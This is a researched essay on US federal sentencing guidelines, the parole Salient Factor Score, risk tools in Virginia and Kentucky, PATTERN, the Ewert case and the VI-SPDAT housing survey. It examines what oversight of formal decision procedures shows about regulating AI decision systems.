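A machine could apply a rule exactly as an official would and still provoke more objections. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would tolerate machine judges, because voters couldn't influence them through appointments. Posner also said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it," in a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

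These predictions are about courts and apply best to decisions that involve discretion. A points table leaves no room for discretion in most cases. The political choices are in the table, and residents can argue with the city council about the three points subtracted for an eviction whether a clerk or a computer does the subtraction. A family may still want a person to hear why the landlord's notice shouldn't count. That is a reason to provide a human appeal in all three branches, since a family whose clerk won't listen has the same complaint.

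### What a shared file leaves out

In all of these experiments, someone else had already established the facts. In practice, officials help establish them, and their methods differ. Surveys reviewed by the U.S. Sentencing Commission found that probation officers in some federal districts interview prosecution witnesses and examine laboratory reports, while officers in others copy the prosecutor's version of the crime into their own report. The federal sentencing grid can therefore be applied to different facts for two people who did the same thing, and a language model that applied it perfectly would reproduce the difference. Partridge and Eldridge thought that, on balance, giving every judge an identical report had made disparity look smaller than it was.

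Experiments can also understate how well people perform at work. The judges in the car accident case had no clerks, no colleagues to consult and less than an hour. But they were real judges working from realistic case documents, which *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) treats as a condition for drawing conclusions about actual courts. In most studies, lay people behave very differently from judges on legal tasks.

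Court records avoid the artificial setting, but they can hide disparities between judges. No two judges sentence the same defendant, so researchers have to compare averages. In *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999) study courthouses that assign cases at random, so that each judge's caseload should be similar, and they call the differences between judges' averages the "tip of the iceberg". Suppose one judge gives drug dealers six years and fraudsters two, another does the reverse, and each sees equal numbers of both. Both judges average four years, so comparing their averages shows no disparity, though every defendant's sentence would have been four years longer or shorter with the other judge.

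## Forty years of data on US federal sentencing guidelines

Federal judges in the United States have used a sentencing grid since November 1987, and an agency called the Sentencing Commission collects the results. Judges, lawyers and probation officers apply the grid, so the record shows what happens when people run a detailed formal procedure under a permanent overseer. Judges had to follow the grid in most cases until 2005, and since then they have only had to consider it.

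### One sentence, worked through the grid

The sentencing grid has 43 rows for offence level and six columns for criminal history. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* counts 258 boxes, each containing a range in months. A hypothetical defendant has sold 600 grams of powder cocaine from an apartment he rented for that purpose. His range comes from the tables in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), which the Commission sent to Congress in April with an effective date of 1 November.

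1. The drug table sets a base offence level of 24 for at least 500 grams but less than 2 kilograms of powder cocaine.
2. Keeping premises for drug dealing adds 2 levels, for a total of 26.
3. Earlier sentences give him 5 criminal history points, and anyone with 4 to 6 points is in Category III.
4. Row 26 and column III meet at 78–97 months.

Pleading guilty usually lowers the offense level by two, or by three if the prosecutor asks for the extra level. A three-level reduction would bring the defendant down to level 23, which has a range of 57 to 71 months. But a separate statute sets a five-year minimum for 500 grams of powder cocaine, so the judge can't go below 60 months unless he qualifies for an exception.

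The arithmetic takes a minute, but the second step needs judgment. The court has to decide whether dealing was one of the main uses of the apartment or only incidental, based on how often the defendant used it for drugs and how often for lawful purposes. It is unclear whether a man who lives in his apartment and sometimes sells from the kitchen would get the extra two levels, just as it was unclear whether the housing applicant had had an "eviction".

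The judge then weighs the range against other factors in the sentencing statute and chooses a sentence inside or outside the range. Until November 2025, the judge considered the manual's listed grounds for "departing" from the range before doing this. The Commission removed that step to simplify the process.

For most offences, the first commissioners set the original sentencing ranges near the average of past sentences. *The Integral Role of Federal Probation Officers in the Guidelines System* (Pryor, 2017) describes how they obtained records of nearly 100,000 cases from 1983 to 1985, then had probation officers code 10,500 of them in detail. The main exceptions were drug trafficking and some white-collar and violent crimes. Congress had made clear that it wanted longer sentences for these, so the commissioners relied less on the data, and least of all for the drug table.

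### An agency that collects every sentence

The U.S. Sentencing Commission is an independent agency within the judicial branch. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes a bipartisan body of up to seven voting members appointed by the President for six-year terms with the Senate's consent, at least three of whom are federal judges. The Commission also trains the people who apply the guidelines, and in 2025 it answered more than 3,000 of their questions through its helpline.

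Within 30 days of a judgment, the court must send the U.S. Sentencing Commission the charges, the judgment, the judge's reasons, the probation officer's presentence report and any plea agreement. Judge Pryor, then the Commission's acting chair, says most of its data comes from the presentence reports. Probation officers had written more than 1.7 million of them by 2017. The Commission's *Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics* covers 66,662 cases for fiscal year 2025. The Commission publishes its figures every year and makes most of the underlying information available to researchers.

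The Commission can also change the rules. It generally sends amendments to Congress by 1 May, and they take effect on 1 November unless Congress blocks them. It has amended the manual several hundred times.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission used its records of past cases to prepare this year's amendments. It checked how often courts had applied each of the manual's 298 "specific offense characteristics", the items that raise or lower an offense level, and deleted 26 that had not been applied once in five years. It also replaced five confusing guidelines on multiple convictions with one. Before the Commission adopted the new version, its staff estimated the effect on past cases. Of the nearly 11,000 defendants with multiple counts in fiscal 2024, 93% would have received the same sentence, and the average for the whole group would have fallen from 99.5 months to 98.9. Few agencies know this much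 about a rule before they adopt it, and the Commission could make the estimate only because the procedure was formal and the records had been kept.

Other changes came late. Offence levels for theft and fraud depend on the dollar loss, and the Commission had last adjusted the thresholds for inflation in 2015. Prices rose by 36% between 2014 and 2025, so the thresholds became harsher every year without anyone deciding that they should. A $100,000 fraud added eight levels under the old thresholds and adds six under the new ones.

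Inflation alone would have moved the $95,000 threshold to about $129,000, but the Commission rounds amounts above $100,000 to the nearest $50,000, so the threshold became $150,000. Someone who steals $140,000 gets two fewer levels because of the rounding. A rule can produce an arbitrary result like this without a computer, and the result would be hard to find if the table were not published.

Appeal courts provide a second check, since defendants and prosecutors can both challenge a sentence. For most of the guidelines' history, the courts have treated the Commission's commentary as the authoritative reading of its rules. The Supreme Court heard argument in October 2026 on whether they should continue to. Balls & Strikes' *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026) reports that the case concerns Kendrick Beaird, who pleaded guilty to possessing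 a gun illegally and got six years. The guideline sets a longer sentence for a gun that can take a "large capacity magazine", which the commentary defines as one holding more than 15 rounds. Beaird's magazine held 17, which he says is an ordinary size.

Justice Gorsuch found it odd that the commentary should bind judges when the guidelines themselves no longer do. Justice Alito asked how else a judge was supposed to decide what "large" means. His concern is reasonable, because judges who had to define it themselves could easily choose different numbers, and two people with the same gun would get different sentencing ranges. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* reports that the Court appeared sceptical of Beaird's argument and that some justices worried about thousands of prisoners asking for new sentences.

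### Did judges become more alike?

Congress created the guidelines mainly because sentences depended too much on the judge. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Presentencing, Inter-Judge, and Regional Disparity*, part of its review of the system's first fifteen years, describes a 1981 survey in which 264 federal judges sentenced invented defendants. Judges who cared most about deterrence and keeping offenders off the streets gave sentences at least ten months longer, on average, than judges with other priorities. The 1974 experiment with 50 judges had found differences of many years.

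Measuring the same thing in real courts is harder, and one early attempt shows how it can go wrong. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, took cases from before the guidelines, worked out which box of the grid each would have fallen into, and compared them with later cases in the same box. Sentences varied less under the guidelines in 57 of 58 groups. Hofer and colleagues think this comparison was biased in the guidelines' favour. The earlier judges had never seen the grid and gave different weight to factors such as drug quantity, so their sentences were bound to look scattered when sorted by the grid's categories.

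Many courthouses assign cases to judges by lottery, which allows a fairer comparison. If two judges in the same building each receive 200 cases at random, a large gap between their average sentences must come mostly from the judges. Some gap will arise by luck. If individual sentences have a standard deviation of 50 months, the typical chance difference between the two averages is

50 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 5 months

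so a gap of 4 months would mean nothing, while a gap of 15 would be hard to explain away. The researcher does not need to know which facts about a case ought to matter, or to have recorded them all, because the lottery balances them.

Hofer and colleagues used this method to compare sentences before and after the guidelines. Differences between judges fell significantly overall, a success they call "modest but meaningful". But some kinds of case showed no improvement, others improved only in some cities, and there were signs that differences between regions had grown, particularly for drug trafficking. Two of the three researchers worked for the Commission, so they were evaluating their employer's work, though they couldn't choose which cases each judge received.

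Outside academics reached a similar result the same year. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) estimated that the expected difference in average sentence between two typical judges fell from about 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986 and 1987 to about 11%, or 3.9 months, between 1988 and 1993. The gap shrank less in months than in percentage terms because sentences were getting longer.

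Averages hide any differences that cancel out across a judge's cases. Parole also complicates the comparison. Before 1987, a parole board decided how long most federal prisoners served, and it had its own guidelines, which Hofer and colleagues say had already reduced disparity in time served. When Congress abolished parole, the sentence a judge announced became roughly the time a prisoner served. The fall in disparity between announced sentences therefore overstates what changed for prisoners.

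### After the grid became advisory

Many judges disliked the guidelines from the start, and more than 200 declared them unconstitutional before the Supreme Court upheld them in 1989. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Court held that the mandatory guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because judges were raising sentences based on facts that no jury had found. It kept the guidelines but made them advisory. As Pryor recounts, the Court later added that judges must still give them serious consideration because they rest on evidence from thousands of sentencing decisions.

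*Booker* is useful as evidence because it gave judges more freedom to override the sentencing table, while the table and the people applying it stayed the same. Crystal Yang, a legal scholar and economist, linked more than 600,000 defendants to their judges for *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014). She found that differences between judges had doubled since the guidelines became advisory. Judges appointed after *Booker* seemed less attached to the table than those who had worked under the mandatory guidelines. The Commission's 2019 study of 30 cities also found that in most of them, sentences increasingly depended on which judge in the courthouse got the case.

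The doubling may exaggerate *Booker*'s effect somewhat, because Congress had tightened the rules on departures in 2003 and sentences may have been unusually uniform just before the ruling. Even so, much of the consistency seems to have come from judges being required to follow the guidelines, rather than from the existence of a written procedure.

Giving judges more freedom did not clearly help the people whom the rules had treated harshly. In *Free at Last?* (2015), Yang found that Black defendants' sentences rose by almost two months relative to white defendants' after *Booker*. This was partly because prosecutors responded by charging Black defendants with offences that carried longer mandatory minimums. Judges can use an override to show mercy, but these figures give no reason to expect that they will do so evenly.

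Judges now sentence outside the range in about half of cases. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, 48.6% of sentences were within it in fiscal 2016, 41.9% in 2022 and 51.5% in 2025. "Variances", in which a judge relies on the general sentencing statute instead of grounds in the manual, rose from 25.5% of cases to about 33% in 2023 and then fell to 31.2%. The recent rise in within-range sentences does not show that sentencing has become uniform again, because it could come from a change in the kinds of cases that prosecutors bring, and even within the cocaine seller's range, two judges' sentences can differ by 19 months.

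### Who decides what goes into the grid

When a grid limits judges, the facts of a case matter more, and people other than the judge control many of them. The table shows how the cocaine seller's sentencing range, before any reduction for a guilty plea, depends on which facts reach the court. He has 5 criminal history points in every case.

| What the court's file shows | Offence level | Range in months |
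|---|---|---|
| 600 grams of powder, apartment kept for dealing | 26 | 78–97 |
| 600 grams of powder, nothing about the apartment | 24 | 63–78 |
| 450 grams of powder, apartment kept for dealing | 24 | 63–78 |
| 450 grams of powder, nothing about the apartment | 22 | 51–63 |
| 600 grams of crack, apartment kept for dealing | 32 | 151–188 |

Police can move a dealer from one row of the drug quantity table to another before anyone has charged him. Undercover officers who have bought 450 grams from him can arrest him then, or they can first make another purchase that takes the total past 500 grams. The U.S. Sentencing Commission describes this tactic and a cruder one, in which police persuade a dealer to cook his powder cocaine into crack before selling it to them. Judges have treated the second tactic as a reason for a lower sentence.

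Prosecutors have more ways to lower a sentence. They choose the charge, and a lesser charge may have a statutory maximum below the guideline range. In fact bargaining, they agree with the defence on a quantity of drugs or leave out a gun. In date bargaining, the two sides agree on when the crime happened so that a more lenient edition of the guidelines manual applies. Only the prosecutor can ask for the reduction for defendants who help convict others.

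The probation officer's report should reveal when a plea agreement misstates the facts, but officers often depend on the prosecutor for their information. In a mid-1990s survey cited by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, probation offices in 43% of 85 districts said that the calculations in plea agreements rested on complete and accurate facts half the time or less. These are officers' impressions, not a count of cases. Most judges in an earlier survey thought that plea agreements caused unwarranted disparity in only some or a few cases, but judges would be unlikely to know if the two sides had agreed to keep a fact from them.

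The important difference for oversight is accountability. A judge who went outside the range had to give reasons on the record, which an appeal court could review, while a prosecutor who reached the same sentence by leaving out the apartment usually didn't have to explain it to anyone. The Commission has tried to catch such cases by adding cross-references, under which the judge applies the guideline for what the defendant actually did even if the charge understates it. By its fifteen-year review, the Commission had more than quintupled the number of cross-references, but some prosecutors and courts treated them as optional.

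An auditor who started from the presentence report would find every calculation in the table correct. Oversight of a formal procedure therefore has to include the people who supply its inputs, including prosecutors, over whom the Sentencing Commission has little authority. This limit applies to laws that cover decision procedures in general as well as to laws that cover only AI.

### Crack and powder cocaine

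Crack is a smokable form of cocaine made from the powder. In 1986 Congress set a five-year minimum sentence for selling 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder, a ratio of 100 to 1. The Commission then applied the ratio throughout its drug table, so that 28 grams of crack counted the same as 2.8 kilograms of powder. Most people sentenced for crack were Black.

The rule was neutral on its face, and judges could apply it flawlessly. It even scored well on some of the usual measures of fairness. Before the guidelines, researchers could explain 30 to 40 percent of the variation in federal sentences with the facts they had about each case. By the fifteen-year review, the U.S. Sentencing Commission put the figure at over 80 percent. That is progress in transparency, but sentences also become easier to explain when every judge gives a factor the same harsh weight.

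Studies of racial bias could also miss unfairness in the guidelines themselves. Hofer and colleagues report that the gap in average sentences between white defendants and Black and Hispanic defendants grew after the guidelines took effect. Yet studies that adjusted for legally relevant factors found little or no effect of race. One of those factors was the offence level, which already included the crack ratio, so adjusting for it removed the ratio's effect before researchers looked for a racial gap. The studies could show that judges were applying the table evenly, but showing that the table was fair required examining whether crack deserved its weight.

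The Commission had the sentencing records and reviewed the evidence on crack and powder cocaine, and in 1995 it sent Congress an amendment that would have treated the two drugs alike in the guidelines. Congress passed a law to reject it, the first time it had blocked one of the Commission's amendments. The Commission kept recommending a lower ratio, and in 2007 it reduced the offence levels for crack by two, which Congress allowed. But it could not change the mandatory minimums, which stayed at 100 to 1 until the Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 raised the threshold for the five-year minimum from 5 grams of crack to 28. In the same act, Congress told the Commission to add some new increases, including the two levels that the cocaine seller received for keeping premises.

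The overseer identified the problem and proposed a remedy within eight years of the first sentences under the grid, but Congress took another fifteen years to act. The overseer could measure the problem because the law required every court to send in its files. It was able to correct dollar thresholds and unused items, which few legislators cared about, but not the item that did the most damage.

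One can defend the arrangement because how severely to punish a drug crime is a political choice, and it is reasonable for elected legislators to have the last word over seven appointees. Legislators who overrule the evidence also do it in public, where voters can hold them to account. But that accountability did little for people serving long sentences for small amounts of crack. A regulator with the same powers over an AI system would have had the same trouble, because covering a procedure does not help much if the overseer can only report what is wrong with it.

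The 2010 act lowered the ratio to about 18 to 1, and the table that the U.S. Sentencing Commission published in 2026 keeps that ratio at every level. If the cocaine seller had sold 28 grams of powder from his apartment, his range would be 21–27 months, compared with 78–97 months for the same amount of crack.

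## Field studies of risk scores in courts, prisons and housing services

Before Congress abolished parole for new federal crimes, officials used a grid to decide how much of a sentence most federal prisoners would serve. The row depended on the seriousness of the crime, and the column on the Salient Factor Score, an actuarial tool that an examiner could calculate by hand. Hoffman (1983), in *Screening for Risk*, dates the use of such a tool with explicit guidelines to 1972. Several states later gave similar scores to judges. Parole and court records show how officials acted on these scores.

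### The federal parole score, item by item

The table lists the scoring items in the U.S. Parole Commission's *Paroling policy guidelines* (2013), in which a high score means a low risk, and applies them to an invented prisoner. He robbed a bank at 42 and had two theft convictions from the previous ten years. He had served six months for one of them and left jail five years before the robbery.

| Item | Points available | The bank robber | His points |
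|---|---|---|---|
| A. Earlier convictions | 3 for none, 2 for one, 1 for two or three, 0 for more | Two | 1 |
| B. Earlier terms in custody of more than 30 days | 2 for none, 1 for one or two, 0 for more | One | 1 |
| C. Age at the crime, combined with the number of terms | 0 to 3, with most for older people with few terms | 42, one term | 3 |
| D. No release from custody in the three years before the crime | 1 | Free for five years | 1 |
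| E. Not on probation or parole, in custody or on the run | 1 | None of these | 1 |
| F. Aged 41 or over, if the other items total 9 or less | 1 | 42 | 1 |

His total is 8, which puts him in the best of four bands. Robbery is in the fifth of eight categories of seriousness. For that band and category, the table gives 24–36 months in custody before release. With one point fewer, he would be in the next band, at 36–48 months.

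One point can therefore add a year to a prisoner's time in custody, and some of the items are open to interpretation. Suppose a court had given the robber "unsupervised" probation, which was still running when he robbed the bank. A strict examiner might take away the point for item E. Under the Commission's scoring manual, however, probation normally doesn't count if nobody was meant to supervise it. The manual has pages of such rules. Hitchhiking and public drunkenness never count as convictions. Resisting arrest counts only if it was a felony or if the sentence was more than 30 days in custody or at least a year's probation. The housing clerk who has to decide whether a landlord's notice was an "eviction" has no comparable rules to follow.

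Even so, the definitions needed regular revision. Thirty years after the tool's first use, almost all the amendments in the U.S. Parole Commission's *Paroling, Recommitting, and Supervising Federal Prisoners* (2002) corrected or clarified the scoring instructions.

The Commission can depart from the range in either direction. For example, it may treat a crime as worse than its category suggests because of extreme cruelty, or as less serious because a car thief wanted only a joyride. It can also reject the risk estimate on clinical grounds. The manual names facts that might justify this, such as serious military misconduct, which the score ignores, or a long period without crime that is still shorter than the ten years needed to wipe out an old record. For the most serious crimes, the grid has no upper limits, but the Commission must specify its reasons if it goes more than 48 months above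 the lower limit. Published grounds don't guarantee fair overrides, but they give a prisoner something more definite to dispute than a judge's unexplained preference.

### Testing and revising the score in public

In 1974, a federal appeals court ruled in *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* that the Commission's predecessor had to give public notice and invite comments before adopting rules of this kind. The duty applied because a government agency was making rules, regardless of who or what would do the scoring. The parole authorities kept their written guidelines and went on revising them in public for decades. This is evidence against Haim's worry that such duties push agencies towards informal methods, though it comes from only one agency, which had already committed itself to a formal procedure.

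In 1995, for example, the U.S. Parole Commission added the point for people aged 41 or over. By then, federal parole covered only people whose crimes dated from before November 1987, and their average age was 43. The Commission explained in *Paroling, Recommitting, and Supervising Federal Prisoners* (1995) that its research showed offenders tend to "burn out". A 50-year-old with three convictions and three terms in custody, it said, may be a better risk than a 25-year-old with two of each. Both men score 4 on the first three items in the table above, and the new point separates them.

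In public comments on the draft, someone noticed that it was unclear when a crime that lasts for years was "committed", so the Commission specified the date the crime began. Another comment was that the original research had used age at release. The Commission answered that it couldn't use that age, because a prisoner's release date depends on the score.

Validation went on alongside these revisions. Maxfield, Harer and colleagues, in a report for the Sentencing Commission, cite a first study from 1974 and a retest from 1976. For the age item, the Parole Commission had research from 1984 on 3,954 people released between 1970 and 1972 and 2,333 released in 1978. The Bureau of Prisons then tested the revised score on 1,205 people released in 1987. The measure was the Mean Cost Rating (MCR), which is 0 for a useless tool and 1 for a perfect one, and which converts to the AUC used for bail and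 credit scores:

AUC = (1 + MCR) ÷ 2

The rating rose from 0.54 to 0.56, so the AUC went from 77% to 78%, a small gain on a score that already ranked people well. The Commission called 0.56 the highest figure recorded for any validated tool of this type. About 5% of the prisoners in the sample moved to a better band. People who had already had a hearing got the new score at their next one, and the Commission had to make a new decision if the score lowered their range.

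The tester and the Commission both belonged to the Justice Department, so this was not an outside audit. Good prediction also doesn't show that the parole grid reduced crime or made decisions more equal. Validation didn't settle which factors the score should include, either. The researchers who built the first version left out arrests without a conviction, although these predicted reoffending, because they thought it wrong to hold such arrests against anyone. Earlier versions included employment and heroin dependence, but the current one includes neither.

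The system the score was built for has ended, but the U.S. Parole Commission still applies the score to some prisoners from the District of Columbia. Under regulations in force in February 2026, it combines the score with points for what they did before and during imprisonment.

### What Virginia's judges did with a tick in a box

Unlike parole examiners, whose own agency wrote their risk score, judges in Virginia were given a score written by others and were free to ignore it. The state's legislators had abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, they wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. From July 2002, a probation officer or prosecutor filled in a risk worksheet for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no violent record and whose recommended sentence was jail or prison.

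The state's sentencing commission had derived the items from 1,500 past cases. They included sex, employment, marital status and criminal record, but age was especially important. Being under 30 added 13 points, compared with 9 for five or more earlier spells in jail or prison. If the total was low enough, the cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment".

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, used two comparisons to measure the tick's effect. The first was between people just below the cutoff and people just above it. The two groups are much alike except that only the first gets the tick, so a sudden jump in sentences at the cutoff is probably due to the tick. (An officer could have lowered a score to help someone, but Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of this.) Those just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points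 more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. But judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases where it appeared.

The second comparison was between the periods before and after the worksheet arrived. Crime or court policy might have changed at the same time, so Stevenson and Doleac subtracted the change among people who were not eligible for the worksheet:

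effect = (eligible after − eligible before) − (ineligible after − ineligible before)

The effects on the share of people incarcerated and on the length of sentences were both close to zero. This is compatible with the jump at the cutoff. Suppose judges used to incarcerate 75% of eligible defendants. If half of them now get a tick, and judges incarcerate 72% of that half and 78% of the other half, the gap is 6 points but the total is still 75%. The legislators had meant the tick only to reduce sentences, but judges apparently took its absence as advice to be stricter.

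A separate worksheet for sex offenders could change the recommended range only by raising its top, by 50%, 100% or 300%. Yet after its introduction, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores made judges more willing to be lenient, because they could point to the worksheet if the person committed another crime. Several judges told them they thought this way. The explanation is plausible, though the sentencing data can't confirm it. Nobody could have predicted the result from the worksheet's accuracy or the rules for its use.

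Reoffending didn't fall either. The main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years. One reason is that judges often departed from the worksheet's recommendations for young defendants. After the worksheet was introduced, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the worksheet. The judges' overrides spared many young people incarceration, but gave up some of the reduction in crime that the worksheet was supposed to deliver.

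Not all these overrides were mistakes. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because the young are less to blame, even though they are more likely to offend again. The judges were deciding what people deserved as well as considering the risk that the worksheet predicted. In the later published version (Stevenson and Doleac 2024), strict adherence to the recommendations would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. Legislators should decide whether to accept that trade-off, but in Virginia judges decided it through thousands of individual overrides, while the 13 points stayed the same.

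Judges were less even-handed on race when they overrode the worksheet. Statewide, the worksheet had no detectable effect on the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants, although the data couldn't rule out a 12% relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. In the courts that relied on the worksheet most, the gap grew. Black defendants had higher scores, partly because of the items on earlier incarceration, employment and marriage. Judges were also lenient with high-scoring white defendants more often than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

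Whether a defendant benefited depended on who handled the case. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* (2020) found that Virginia judges varied greatly in their use of the tool, and that those surveyed disagreed about whether it belonged in sentencing at all. About 30% of the defendants who seemed eligible never got a worksheet. Some were probably ineligible for reasons the older records don't show, but officials at the sentencing commission said staff were more likely to skip the worksheet when a prosecutor had already agreed to a fixed sentence. Use of the scores also seemed to decline over time.

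### Kentucky, where the effect wore off

The same drift appeared in Kentucky's bail decisions. The state has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, but a law that took effect in June 2011 made the score a mandatory part of the decision. The law also recommended that judges not demand money bail from lower-risk defendants. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson studied more than a million cases from before and after the change.

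The Intercept (2020) reports that in the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told the news site. Even at first, the share of people who got out of jail rose by much less than 13 points, presumably because some of those who no longer had to pay would have found the money for bail anyway.

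A change like this can widen racial gaps without any judge treating two defendants differently. Suppose rural judges take the new recommendation seriously and raise the share of defendants they release without bail by 20 percentage points, while city judges raise it by only 5. If 80% of white defendants appear in rural courts and 80% of Black defendants in city courts, the white release rate rises by 17 points and the Black rate by 8. Stevenson and Doleac say that the early studies of pretrial scores found wider racial gaps after courts adopted the scores, and that most of the increase came from regional differences of this kind.

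But judges' overrides also contributed. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) compared Black and white defendants in Kentucky who had the same risk level. Among defendants with moderate scores, judges were more likely to reject the recommendation and require money bail if the defendant was Black. Judges seem to have interpreted the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. An audit of the score alone would have missed this, because the score was identical.

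Albright later used Kentucky's law to separate the effect of a risk score, which predicts what a defendant will do, from the effect of a recommendation about how the judge should act on it. The two are usually introduced together, but Kentucky's judges already had the scores, so the main change in 2011 was the recommendation, which applied only to defendants below a cutoff. Albright reasoned that if judges cared only about predictions, the recommendation should not affect bail. If they also worried about blame, a recommendation to be lenient would reduce the blame they faced for a visible mistake, and they would release more of the people it covered. Bail decisions did change, which supports the second theory and fits what the Virginia judges said about low scores. Some of the effects usually credited to "the algorithm" may therefore come from a recommendation that an official added to the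 score.

These studies give better evidence about judges' behaviour than about the tools. The 2011 law also changed drug penalties and other parts of criminal justice, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mix the effects of all these changes. Virginia's sentencing commission records every policy change, so Stevenson and Doleac could check that nothing else important had changed in July 2002. A randomised trial isolates the score's effect better, as in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers gave a judge the score in some cases and withheld it in others. None of these designs can show whether a different tool would have done better, or whether the same tool would work in a court where judges had to follow it.

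A Kentucky programme automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail or a judge's decision. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems*, estimates that it cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests before trial rose by 0.7 points, which is too small to distinguish from no change. Because the programme covered only people facing minor charges, these figures aren't directly comparable with those for the 2011 law. Still, a rule that takes effect automatically can evidently have much larger effects, good or bad, than advice that a judge may forget. That is an argument for heavier duties on binding procedures, including those run by hand, since a clerk can release people from a list as automatically as a computer can.

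### Duties to validate

The federal prison system's current score, PATTERN, is closer to a binding procedure, because prisoners generally need a low enough risk level before they can leave early using credits from courses and work. The First Step Act of 2018 requires such a tool and defines it as an objective and statistically validated method of collecting and evaluating information. The definition doesn't mention computers. Every year, the attorney general must review and validate the system and publish the results.

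Early on, outsiders had trouble checking the prison risk tool. In *Open Risk Assessment*, Garrett and Stevenson (2020) concluded that several key choices either could not be verified or had inadequate support, including the thresholds between risk levels and the validation data. A list of items and points is of limited use to a prisoner if nobody will explain why the cutoff between "low" and "medium" risk was set where it was.

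The required reviews then found errors in how PATTERN had been specified and scored, which had put about 14,000 people in the wrong risk category. The Justice Department acknowledged these errors in a report published in December 2021 and corrected them in a new version. The department also found that PATTERN overestimated the risk of general reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners, and underestimated the risk of violent reoffending for some groups. The new version did not remove these differences. Mistakes in a formula are easy to fix once someone checks for them, but unequal errors are harder to remove when groups have different rearrest rates, as with COMPAS.

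Some states have set similar requirements for scores used before trial. A 2019 California law applies to any "instrument", including a paper checklist, that a pretrial agency uses to determine a defendant's risk. Agencies had to validate their tools by July 2021 and must revalidate them at least every three years. The state's Judicial Council has published validation studies of counties in its pilot programme, so the requirement is at least feasible.

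*How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* (2023), by HRDAG, a non-profit group that analyses human rights data, warns that US jurisdictions rarely validate these tools on local cases. This is a general judgment, not a count of which jurisdictions obey which laws, but it fits the incentives. A county can borrow a points table from another state for free, while a local study costs money and may show that the table doesn't work. HRDAG also warns that judges rely too heavily on scores when they are short of time. Records from Kentucky and Virginia suggest that judges instead rely on them too little, at least once the tools are no longer new.

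### Prison tools never tested on Indigenous people

A court can also require that risk tools be validated even if no statute mentions them. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in Canada, objected to five psychological and actuarial tools that the federal prison service used to assess his psychopathy and his risk of reoffending. An assessor scores these tools using files and interviews. Ewert argued that nobody had shown the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners, because researchers had developed and tested them on mostly non-Indigenous people.

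The Supreme Court of Canada agreed with him in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) on a narrow statutory ground, but rejected his constitutional claims. Canada's corrections statute requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that information it uses about an offender is accurate. The service argued that this covered only facts in a file, such as dates and convictions, but the majority held that it also covered test scores. Ewert didn't have to prove that the tools were wrong about him. The service had breached its duty because it had known of the concern for years and kept using the tools without researching whether the concern was justified.

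This is oversight based on the procedure, though nobody designed it that way, and it covered tools that an AI law would leave out. But the remedy was weak. The court declared that the service had broken the law, but didn't forbid the tools or set a date for validating them. Prisoners had to wait while the prison service began research on how well its tools work for Indigenous prisoners.

In 2022 the Auditor General of Canada examined a different instrument, the scale the service uses to choose a prisoner's security level. Staff had overridden up to 53% of the scale's minimum-security ratings for Indigenous women, and up to 27% for other women, to place them at a higher level. Validating the scale would not have fixed this disparity, just as an accurate score did not stop Kentucky's judges from treating the same risk level differently.

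### A housing survey that spread before anyone tested it

The VI-SPDAT is a real counterpart to the invented housing table. OrgCode and Community Solutions released this short survey in 2013 to rank homeless people by need. A worker or volunteer reads out questions about health, drug use, violence and time on the street, then adds up the answers. For a single adult, the total runs from 0 to 17. People who score 8 or more are candidates for permanent housing with support, and those who score 4 to 7 are candidates for shorter-term help with rent. Those who score below 4 are not candidates for any housing help.

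The tool spread across the United States largely because it was free and quick. Federal funding rules required communities to assess homeless people in a standardised way but didn't require a validated tool, and hundreds of communities picked this one.

In 2018 Molly Brown and colleagues published a study of almost 1,500 people in one Midwestern community who had taken a scored housing survey. The same person often got a different score on a second survey or from a different interviewer, and scores did not predict who would return to homeless services. The scores were added up the same way each time, so the differences came from the answers. A man may tell an interviewer he has just met that he doesn't use drugs, then give a different answer to a worker he has known for a month. With a cutoff of 8, that one answer can decide whether he gets an apartment.

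A 2019 analysis by C4 Innovations of communities in Oregon, Virginia and Washington found that white people scored higher on the survey, on average, than people of colour and were therefore more likely to get priority for supportive housing. This doesn't prove that the survey was biased, since the groups' needs might differ, and the communities had no independent measure of need to test that. But there is reason to suspect bias, because several questions ask people to disclose illness, drug use or trouble with the police, and those with the most reason to distrust officials may disclose least.

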